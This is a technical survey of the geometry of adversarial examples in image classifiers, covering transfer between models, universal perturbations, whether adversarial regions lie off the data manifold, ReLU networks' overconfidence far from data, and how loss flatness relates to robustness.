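An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network it was not made for. Transfer is easy to explain if the networks put their boundaries in nearly the same places. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether they do by moving in a straight line from each digit until the label changed, first for one model and then for another. They used three kinds of direction: towards an adversarial example, the nearest image of another class, and a random image.

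For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and an undefended second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. The gap was 0.63 when the second network had been adversarially trained, so an attacker needed a change of about 2.3 to cross both boundaries, well within the budget of 5. This is evidence that early adversarial training hardly moved the boundaries, but the experiment predates the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which makes networks much harder to fool.

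Different models often share adversarial regions, but not always. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then added a pattern to two central pixels of every image. The pattern identified the digit perfectly, but a linear model cannot use it. Both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that worked on one no longer worked on the other. So two models may have quite different adversarial regions if they rely on different features of the same images.

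Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, cite the figure of 25 shared dimensions to argue that nobody can test a model against every adversarial region. They recommend testing with attacks from a few substitute models, some similar to the target and some very different. The conclusion is reasonable, but the figure supports it only weakly. It comes from one pair of simple networks on handwritten digits, and the convolutional pair shared only about two dimensions.

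### One perturbation for many images

If the gradients at different images point in similar directions, a single perturbation, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can fool a network on many of them. Tramèr and colleagues built a simple one from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Without using any model, they added the same change of length 4 to every 7 and its opposite to every 3. A person could still read the digits easily. The accuracy of a linear model fell from 98.2% to 39%, that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%.

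In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) study how well an attacker can do when limited to a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. A universal perturbation is the case k = 1. For a linear classifier and a random subspace, the gradient's projection onto the subspace is about √(k/d) times as long as the full gradient. The attacker therefore needs changes about √(d/k) times as long as an unrestricted attacker would. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with 10,000 dimensions, so that a typical input has length 100, and the boundary passes through their centre. An attacker limited to 100 random dimensions can then flip at least 68% of one class with changes of length 10.

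An attacker does much better with a well-chosen subspace than with a random one. If a few directions capture most of the variation in the gradient from image to image, the subspace they span lets the attacker follow most gradients fairly closely. Practical methods that compute universal perturbations from a sample of gradients are based on this reasoning.

Dohmatob and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear classifiers by assuming that the score has limited curvature. This smoothness helps the attacker because the slope at the image still describes the surface some distance away. The lower the curvature, the larger the budgets the proof covers. Low curvature alone therefore makes a steep surface easier to exploit, although a small slope does protect an image.

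Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of restricting the attacker in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*. They ran PGD against an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, but allowed it to change only a random selection of the pixel values. Attacks became much less successful only when they could change fewer than about 10% of the values. Success depended almost entirely on a single number,

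ε · (dimensions available ÷ all dimensions)^(1/q)

where q is 1 for an L-infinity budget and 2 for an L2 budget. An attacker who can change only half of the values needs twice the L-infinity budget, or 1.4 times the L2 budget, to do equally well. The same rule held for smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, and it follows from a linear model.

This rule agrees with the count of perpendicular directions. On a straight surface with k fooling directions in d dimensions, a random subspace needs about d/k dimensions to contain an adversarial example. For an image with 44 fooling directions among 784 pixels, that is about 18 dimensions. Halving the gradient would cut the number of fooling directions from 44 to 11 and raise the number of dimensions needed from 18 to about 71.

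### Images that a network confidently misreads

All of these measurements were made near real images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead looked at the whole space of possible images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. For the class "cat", this set includes many photographs of cats and any other image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

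To sample this set for CIFAR-10, they start with an image of random values between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient that increases the probability of the class, clip any values that leave this range, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times for each class.

They then measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

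(sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²)

The ratio is 4 when the variance is equal in four directions, and 1.06 when it is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in three others. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound on the dimension of a high-dimensional set.

| Set of CIFAR-10-sized images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
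|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary WideResNet | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| CLIP, for "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 | at least 412 |

The space has only 3,072 dimensions, so the ordinary network's samples spread almost equally in every direction. With full-sized pictures and CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, the samples were about as spread out for a string of random letters as for real descriptions.

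Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, and found that the dimension falls as robust accuracy rises. A network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class, and all its samples looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for deer, dog and horse were 80, 133 and 140, and some samples for these classes were recognisable as the animals. The trend was similar on ImageNet. The researchers conclude that networks will not become fully robust until these sets are about as low-dimensional as the images that people recognise.

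### Why a high dimension might mean a nearby wrong answer

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link with a toy model. They replace the perceptual manifold with an ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has an average square of 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The second term is the part that remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image in the other directions. In a space the size of CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

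This shows how a higher dimension can bring a wrong class closer, but it does not explain adversarial examples. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 moves an image by a squared distance of at most 3, far short of 50. The formula also shows that high dimension alone is not enough to bring a class close. For a fully extended ellipsoid, the first term is zero, so the distance depends entirely on R, and a tiny ellipsoid would be almost as far away as a single point.

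### How much of the result comes from the starting noise?

The search starts from random noise, which already spreads in every direction. A million images of pure noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's 3,060. The ordinary network is so easy to fool that the search barely changes the starting images, so the samples keep the spread of the noise. The figure of 3,060 therefore shows that almost any random image is very close to one the network confidently classifies as a cat, but it does not measure the shape of the region independently of where the search began.

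If the search started from photographs instead of noise and again moved each one only slightly, the samples would have roughly the low spread of photographs, although the region would be the same. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs for the class "truck" but did not report the dimension of those samples. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise and varied between networks in the same way, which supports the claim about closeness.

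The starting noise explains less of the result for robust networks, where the search ends at a squared distance of around 600. That is more than the 512 expected between two random images, so the search has replaced most of the original noise. The drop to about 250 is thus a real difference between networks. But a search that stops early produces both a short distance and a high participation ratio, so the dimension and the distance are not separate evidence.

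The word "dimension" can also mislead here. A network's probabilities change continuously, so any image with a probability above 0.9 can move a little in every direction without dropping below that threshold. Strictly, then, every perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, even in the most robust network. The participation ratio describes how evenly the samples spread across directions. The sets for all ten classes can come close to almost every image, but they can't each fill most of the space, because only one class at a time can have a probability above 0.9.

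The threshold also makes the size of the set depend on the network's confidence. In the two-weight logistic model, class 1 has a probability above 0.9 when the score exceeds 2.2. If we multiply the weights by ten, the original score only has to exceed 0.22, so the set grows even though the predicted classes stay the same. Robust networks typically assign the correct class a probability of 60–70% on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes many real photographs from a robust network's set, and some of the trend across the 18 networks may reflect lower confidence.

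### Many small cells?

By contrast, *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) shows that a single perturbation, added to many different images, can make a network assign each one a class chosen for it in advance. Against an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, Fort found perturbations that did this for about 160 images at once, with randomly chosen target classes. Random-noise images were just as easy to attack. A network trained on random labels was easier to attack than one trained on real labels, and averaging the outputs of several networks made the attack harder.

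Fort used these results to estimate how many separate regions surround each image. If a perturbation sends each image to a random one of C classes, the chance that n images all land in their chosen classes is 1/Cⁿ. There must therefore be about Cⁿ regions around each image for a suitable perturbation to exist. With 1,000 classes and 100 images, that is about 10³⁰⁰ regions.

The estimate assumes that perturbations land at random, but optimised perturbations do not. Suppose there are two classes and each image has one flat boundary nearby, facing in its own direction. One perturbation can put each image on whichever side we choose, as long as there are no more images than pixel values, because we can find it by solving a system with one linear equation per image. With n images, the formula would give 2ⁿ regions around each image, when there are only two. A full-sized ImageNet picture has 150,528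 values, so 160 images are far below the limit. This also fits Fort's finding that larger pictures allow more simultaneous changes. The multi-attacks prove that networks are very flexible, but not that the regions are small or numerous.

The perturbations were also large compared with the usual budget of 8/255, so the experiment says little about what lies within that budget.

Another of Fort's experiments suggests that adversarial regions can be long. Fort optimised a perturbation so that a picture of a duck would be classified as a "nematode", a kind of worm, when the perturbation was added once, twice, and so on up to 60 times. The picture also kept that label between those steps and up to about 160 times the perturbation. But adding successive multiples of a different perturbation to a picture of a container ship took it through ten unrelated classes, so a straight line through the space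 can also cross many classes.

### Or one connected region per class?

*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a class forms one connected region or many. It takes two images with the same predicted label and looks for a path between them that never changes the label. The search first tries a straight line. If the line leaves the class, the search shifts its midpoint by the smallest change that restores the label and repeats the process on each half.

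The experiment used 1,000 pairs of images in each of three situations. The first image was always a real photograph, and the second was another photograph, an adversarial image of something else, or a random image altered to get the same label. The results suggest that a path between the two images that keeps the same label always exists, even from a photograph of a puma to noise that the network classifies as a puma. The paths had about ten intermediate points and were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line.

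This evidence is strong but not a proof, because the researchers checked only closely spaced points along each path, and the label could change between them. The search may also have been easy because the networks are weak. When a tiny change can give almost any image almost any label, a path that enters the wrong class is easy to repair.

A theorem by Nguyen and colleagues gives some reason to expect connected regions, but only for certain networks. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) cites their result that every class region is connected if no layer is wider than the one before it, all weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function is continuous and strictly increasing and takes every real value. ReLU does not meet these conditions because it is flat for negative inputs.

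A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) looked for such holes in classifiers' decision regions. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to stretch a surface across it without leaving the class. Whenever part of the surface had the wrong label, they divided it into smaller patches and moved the faulty points back into the class. They filled all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers. On CIFAR-100, they filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained ones, so the method does not succeed automatically. In a test region with a known hole, it correctly failed to fill loops around the hole when the hole was large enough to detect.

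These loops ran between ordinary dataset images, so the result does not directly cover the parts of a region that lie near other classes. The repairs also rely on small changes being able to restore a label, as in the path experiments. Still, nobody has found a separate adversarial region in these networks.

The many label changes that Fort found are compatible with connected regions. The regions are interwoven so closely that a line can cross several of them, even though each may be in one piece. Similarly, a flat cut through a tree's branches shows dozens of separate discs that all belong to one tree. Fawzi and colleagues give an example from a real network, in which a straight line between two photographs of the same class passes through four other classes, but a slightly bent path avoids them all.

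An adversarial dog image that a network classifies as a cat is then on the edge of the same region that contains real cat images, with no boundary between them. Robust training can push that edge further from the dog image, but the cat region still has to exist somewhere, and it can extend through any part of the input space that training does not reach.

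## Do adversarial regions lie off the data manifold?

Adversarial regions mostly lie off the data manifold, as far as anyone can measure. When researchers know or can estimate a dataset's manifold, ordinary attacks find adversarial examples outside it. But networks can also make errors on the manifold, and an attacker can search for those specifically.

If a network's errors lie on the data manifold, training on more natural images should reduce them. If they lie off it, natural images alone cannot correct them, so training needs perturbed images or a smoothness penalty.

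### The angle of departure

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, 2018) built a dataset called FONTS to measure how far adversarial examples lie from a known manifold. A program draws a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it. For a given letter and typeface, the manifold is the set of pictures the program can draw by varying those transformations. Stutz et al. attacked a small convolutional network with PGD and then looked for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example.

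The point on the manifold closest to the perturbed image was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about as long as the perturbation, so the perturbation left the manifold almost at right angles. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they had to estimate the manifold. Around each image, they approximated the manifold with the flat subspace through the image's 50 nearest neighbours.

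A random change to an image would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. An EMNIST image has 784 pixels, so if we remove the part of a random change that lies within a 50-dimensional subspace, the rest still has about √(1 − 50/784), or 97%, of the original length. The measurement therefore shows that adversarial examples leave the manifold, but not that they point away from it more than random changes do.

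Attacks restricted to the manifold give better evidence. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues changed the transformations instead of the pixels. On other datasets, they trained a generative network for each class to turn a short list of numbers into an image, then changed those numbers. On-manifold adversarial examples existed but were much harder to find than ordinary ones. These examples also changed the picture in ways a person can understand, such as removing the tail of an 8.

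Stutz and colleagues regard these on-manifold examples as ordinary generalisation errors. More training data made networks more robust to them but did not affect robustness to ordinary attacks. This suggests that the two kinds of error have different causes. However, a generative network only approximates the manifold, and some of its images were visibly irregular.

### Why training points leave gaps

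In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) attribute adversarial examples to the data manifold's high codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the number of manifold dimensions. If the photographs of one CIFAR-10 class form a manifold of about 20 dimensions, its codimension is about 3,050.

To withstand every perturbation up to size ε, a classifier has to be right at every point within ε of the data manifold. These points form a tube with as many dimensions as the input space, even though the manifold itself may have few. Adversarial training covers only balls of radius ε around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that in some simple settings, adversarial training requires far more training points than other methods do, if we know only that the classifier is right inside those balls.

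A short calculation shows why codimension matters. Suppose the manifold is flat near a point p, and the nearest training point is a distance t from p along the manifold. By Pythagoras's theorem, the ball around the training point extends √(ε² − t²) away from the manifold at p, while the tube extends ε. With c off-manifold dimensions, the ball covers this fraction of the tube's cross-section at p:

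(1 − t²/ε²)^(c/2)

If t is a tenth of ε, the ball covers 99.5% of the cross-section when c is 1, but about 3 parts in ten million when c is 3,000.

The danger here is smaller than the volume suggests, because the uncovered part all lies in the outermost 0.5% of the tube's radius, and an attacker would need almost the whole budget to reach it. The gaps are more serious when parts of the manifold are more than ε from any training point, as is normal for photographs, because the balls then miss those parts. Networks still classify most new photographs correctly, so they learn more than the labels inside the balls, but the proof guarantees nothing about what they learn outside them.

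A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, does not have this problem. Its boundaries lie midway between training points of different classes, so they tend to stay away from the manifold. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) applies the idea to neural networks by replacing the ball around each training point with the point's Voronoi cell, the set of inputs closer to that point than to any other training point.

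### A boundary that hugs the data

If errors lie just off the manifold, the decision boundary must pass very close to it. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) describe how training could produce such a boundary.

The dimpled manifold model can be pictured by placing all natural images on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with cats in some places and bowls of guacamole in others. The boundary between the classes is a second sheet that almost coincides with the first, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than the vertical walls we might expect. In this model, training first pulls the boundary close to the images, usually quickly, and then slowly bends it into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks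 trained on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three.

On this view, an attacker only has to move a cat image a short way down. The perturbation looks like noise rather than guacamole because down is perpendicular to the direction towards real pictures of guacamole. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, so the attacker has to move the image further.

The model also explains an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019). They trained a new network only on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class that the attack produced, and it still classified many ordinary test images correctly. In the dimpled picture, the attack moves cats down and labels them guacamole, and moves guacamole up and labels it cat. To fit those labels, the new boundary has to pass above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamole, which is roughly where the old one was. Real cats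 are therefore on the cat side again.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues object in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2024) that neither this model nor several earlier ones rigorously explain why the same networks withstand large random changes. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and could fool them on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, up to five times as large as the smallest adversarial change they had found. At least one random change fooled the network on only 2.6% of these images.

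This is a gap in the theory, but it does not contradict the model. A random change, like the noise that Tabacof and Valle added, hardly moves an image towards a nearby flat boundary, and a shallow dimple is almost flat at small scales. The results for longer changes are harder to explain. Sutton and colleagues tried 2,000 random changes, up to ten times as long as the adversarial one, and at least one worked on 41% of the vulnerable images. If the boundary were flat, almost none of the images would be affected. So the boundary must bend, or other boundaries must be close by, and a picture with one off-manifold direction does little to explain how that happens across thousands of such directions.

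### Errors on two spheres

The strongest evidence for errors on the manifold comes from the Adversarial Spheres dataset. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) draws points at random from two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The manifold is known exactly, and a point's distance from the origin gives its true class.

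An ordinary attack would change the length of a point and so leave the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues therefore rescaled the point to its original length after every PGD step. This kept it on the same sphere, where its true class cannot change. The attack stopped at the first misclassification.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new random points. Yet from a typical point on the inner sphere, the attack found an error on the same sphere at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Leaving the data manifold therefore cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

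A simpler network shows how errors can be rare and still lie close to correctly classified points. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid centred on the origin, and it is perfect if every axis ends between the two spheres. The network learned a perfect boundary with unlimited training data, but with a million training points, more than 300 of the 500 axes had the wrong length. The estimated error rate was still below one in ten billion, because a random point has a small component along every axis and the errors from axes that are too long and too short cancel out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards axes that are all too long or all too short.

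### From error rate to distance

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on this dataset any classifier with a moderate error rate has errors close to most points. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. The argument has three steps:

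1. Of all error sets that cover a share μ of the sphere, a single round cap has the greatest average distance from the other points. This is a known theorem in geometry.
2. Put the cap at the top of the sphere. The height of a random point is roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, so a cap with share μ begins at a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.
3. Most points have a height close to zero, so they only have to climb about that far to reach the cap.

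For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit on the distance is 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000. The limit holds for every classifier, however smooth its loss surface. Three different network designs came close to it, so on this dataset smoothing could not have helped much without also reducing the number of errors.

The bound does not carry over to real images, because the proof assumes data that vary equally in many directions, while handwritten digits vary mostly in a few. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of digits but was on average 6.59 away from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so the geometry of the data does not prevent a network from being much more robust at the same error rate.

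The number of dimensions also matters. The attack found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, and Pope and colleagues estimated that the manifold of ImageNet photographs has only 26 to 43. With 40 dimensions, the bound on the distance to an error, at a 1% error rate, rises from 0.10 to 0.37. The spheres prove that errors on a manifold can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every point, but they give little reason to expect this of photographs.

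Khoury and Hadfield-Menell add that a sphere has a codimension of only one, and that the experiment used too few training points to cover it. They also show that a classifier can label every point on both spheres correctly and still make errors very close to them. Their example is the decision boundary that gives the most protection against L-infinity attacks. For radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, part of this boundary is, by their formula, at an L2 distance of 0.033 from the inner sphere. A boundary midway between the spheres would be 0.15 from both.

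### Sixty-six million drawings

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) wanted a known manifold of pictures that people can judge. Their dataset, Squiggles, contains 60×60-pixel drawings of curves, and the task is to tell whether a curve crosses itself. In the version they analysed, a program turns 1,200 numbers into a curve, computes the correct answer and draws the picture. An attack that adjusts these numbers instead of the pixels keeps the drawing on the manifold, and the program can check whether the correct answer has changed.

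They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million drawings, using each one only once. They also trained a version with random noise added to the pixels.

| Training images | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 98.8% |
| Clean | On the manifold | 94.8% |
| Clean | On the pixels, L2 budget 0.15 | 12.9% |
| With noise | On the pixels, L2 budget 0.15 | 92.8% |

Keeping the attack on the manifold, or training with noise, reduced successful attacks by more than 90%. The two kinds of attack have budgets in different units, so the comparison is inexact. But Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of on-manifold attack, and the table shows results for the most damaging one. Larger changes often altered the correct answer or made the drawing easier to classify.

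The remaining errors were mostly on difficult drawings. About 53% of the network's ordinary test errors were on drawings very close to the point where the correct answer changes, compared with 6% of all drawings. On-manifold adversarial errors were also closer to that point than typical drawings. By contrast, pixel attacks on the network trained without noise worked on both easy and difficult drawings.

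The noise experiment is harder to interpret. The noise typically had a length of 4.8, which is 32 times the attack budget, so Kindermans and Staats treat the noisy drawings as a thicker manifold that includes the attacked images. But training on noisy copies also favours a smoother input loss surface, and the gain could come from that smoothness as well as from the network having seen the region. PGD was still much more effective than random noise of the same length, even though both stayed within the thicker manifold. Covering a region with random samples therefore does not remove all the errors in it.

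Training with noise works poorly on photographs. Sutton and colleagues found that it made CIFAR-10 networks much less accurate and hardly more robust. One reason may be the amount of data, since 66 million drawings is about 55 times the size of ImageNet's training set. Higher resolution also makes the task harder. On drawings of 120 pixels a side, with the attack budget doubled to allow the same change per pixel, the noise-trained network was 88.5% accurate under attack.

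### Photographs and the unseen manifold

Researchers know the manifolds of synthetic letters, spheres and curves because they designed them. Experiments on these data can show that an effect is possible and separate its causes, but they cannot measure how common the effect is in photographs. Researchers have to estimate the manifold of photographs, and a change of 8/255 may be smaller than the error in that estimate. A different lens or stronger compression also changes a photograph slightly, yet it remains a natural image. So nobody can say with confidence whether a particular adversarial photograph is off the manifold or on an unusual part of it.

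Researchers can still change the gap between data dimension and input dimension by using the same photographs at several resolutions. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) did this for three datasets, at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, and measured the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

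The mean squared change needed for a successful attack fell as resolution rose. For the most robust network on photographs of food, it fell by a factor of almost six between the lowest and highest resolutions. A typical colour value had to change by 1.8% of its range at 64 pixels but only 0.75% at 400. The total L2 distance still rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, because there were 39 times as many values to change. Higher resolution therefore makes attacks less visible without bringing the decision boundary closer in L2 distance.

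The trend also appeared in a model based on CLIP, which resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the size of the network's input cannot be the only cause. The number of values the attacker can change probably matters too, which fits the rule that Godfrey and colleagues found for restricted attacks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks. Higher resolution also adds real detail, so the experiment changes more than the codimension.

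Salvatore and colleagues reject the off-manifold account as a full explanation, because on-manifold adversarial examples exist. They also compared the main directions in which their perceptual manifolds and real photographs vary. Even for the most robust networks, these directions overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. This fits the idea that the perceptual manifolds extend mainly off the data manifold, although the starting noise may again explain part of the result.

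### Far from all data

The adversarial examples above are close to a natural input, even if they are off the manifold. But most of the input space is far from all data, and networks can be confident there too. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if we take almost any input x and multiply it by a large enough number α, a ReLU network assigns some class a probability as close to 1 as we like. The proof goes as follows:

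1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function plus a constant.
2. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and later return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In this last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows in proportion to α.
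4. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

Suppose there are ten classes with equal constants, and the leading logit gains 0.1 on each of the others whenever α rises by 1. The leading class has a probability of 23% at α = 10 and 99.96% at α = 100.

The theorem covers ReLU and leaky ReLU networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, including those with max or average pooling. It requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the last region, which is almost always true in a trained network. The proof does not apply to smooth activations such as GELU, or to layers that rescale their input to a fixed size, because networks that use them are not piecewise linear. Not every classifier becomes highly confident far from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that the probabilities become almost equal there in a radial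 basis function network, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps around the training points.

Image values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker cannot scale an image up indefinitely. To test what happens within that range, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the values back to the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images.

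They then trained a network to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images, using PGD to find the nearby images on which it was most confident. Its clean accuracy did not fall. On noise altered by an attack, its average confidence fell from 100% to 11%, close to the 10% of an even guess, and only 3.4% of the scaled and clipped images still gave a confidence above 95%. Without clipping, scaling still made the network 99.9% confident, but the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. The training moved the confident regions further out but, as the theorem requires, did not remove them.

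## Why can a flat region be a wrong one?

A flat region can be wrong because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss depends on how confident a network is, and networks are often confident when they are wrong. The formula for the curvature in a classifier's last layer doesn't contain the correct label, so a confident mistake is as flat as an equally confident right answer if the features have the same length.

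In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) found such regions by following images step by step through an attack. They called the regions uncanny valleys and wrote that nobody had a satisfying theoretical explanation. Walter and colleagues supplied one in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (ICLR 2026). Their curvature formula explains the valleys well, but the robustness bound they built on it is much less convincing, and as printed it is false for some networks.

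### Turning a changed image into changed weights

The feature extractor φ is every layer of a classifier except the last. It turns an image x into m numbers called features. The last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix W, which has one row per class, to get the logits Wφ(x).

An attack replaces x with x′, which moves the features from φ(x) to φ(x′). We can get this movement by taking the original features, rotating them to point in the direction of the movement, and rescaling them to the right length:

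φ(x′) = φ(x) + ΔAφ(x)

Here A is the rotation, and Δ is the length of the movement divided by the length of φ(x). Because the last layer is linear, the attacked logits are

Wφ(x′) = (W + ΔWA)φ(x)

The left side has the old weights and the attacked image, and the right side has new weights and the clean image. Both sides give the same logits and therefore the same loss. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues introduced this identity in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) to study how well networks generalise to new data.

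In the two-weight logistic model, the features are the inputs themselves. The attack moves the input from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.35, 0.55), a change a third as long as the input and at an angle of 96 degrees to it. The formula then changes the weights from (10, −8) to (7, −11), as we found earlier by rescaling each weight separately.

Suppose the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant L and the features have length at least F. An image change of length ρ then gives a Δ of at most Lρ/F. So a small change to the image corresponds to a small relative change to the last layer's weights, and if the loss is flat with respect to those weights, the attack cannot raise it much. Each image needs its own rotation, so the loss has to be flat at each image, not just on average over the dataset.

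### A curvature formula without the label

To measure this flatness, we need the second derivatives of the loss with respect to W. Let pⱼ be the probability that the network gives class j, and let yⱼ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to row j of W is

(pⱼ − yⱼ) · φ(x)

When we differentiate again, yⱼ disappears because it is a constant. The second derivatives with respect to row j are pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) times the products of pairs of features. Adding up the diagonal entries for all the rows gives the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues:

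‖φ(x)‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Walter and colleagues multiply the trace by the squared length of the weights, because the weight change ΔWA is proportional to the size of W. This gives the relative sharpness that we met earlier, written κ:

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Only the last factor depends on the predicted probabilities. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck, that factor is 0.49. The loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck, but the sharpness is the same in both cases.

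The table gives the values for two classes. The slope is the length of the loss gradient with respect to W when the features have length 1.

| Probability of the predicted class | Σ p(1 − p) | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Slope if right | Slope if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.3 | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.0014 | 1.4 |

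Curvature is highest at the decision boundary and falls off on both sides of it. The slope almost vanishes at a confident right answer, but it is close to its maximum at a confident mistake. So a "flat" wrong region is more like a straight ramp than a plateau, with low curvature but a loss that still changes quickly. Walter and colleagues write that the gradients nearly vanish there, but their derivation shows that this is true only of the loss computed for the label the network predicts. Someone who doesn't know the correct label can compute only that version, in which the mistake looks safe because both slope and curvature are low.

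### How far the bound reaches

To get from sharpness to robustness, Walter and colleagues expand the loss around W in powers of Δ. They assume that the network is at a minimum, which removes the first-order term. The second-order term is at most Δ²κ/2, because no single direction can have more curvature than the trace. They bound the remaining third-order term using the third derivatives of the loss. With k classes and m features, their Proposition 8 states that an image change of length ρ raises the loss by at most

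(L²κ / 2F²) · ρ² + (kmL⁶ / 24F³) · ρ³

If the sharpness is zero, only the second term remains. Setting it equal to a tolerance t, the largest rise in loss we are willing to accept, and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (F / L²) · (24t / km)^(1/3)

So even a perfectly flat loss has a finite radius. With 10 classes, 512 features of total length 1, and a tolerance of ln 10 (about 2.3), the radius is 0.22 if L is 1 and 0.0022 if L is 10. Solving the full inequality for other values of κ shows that sharpness has little effect on the radius.

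| Relative sharpness κ | Radius, L = 1 | Radius, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.0022 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 0.0021 |

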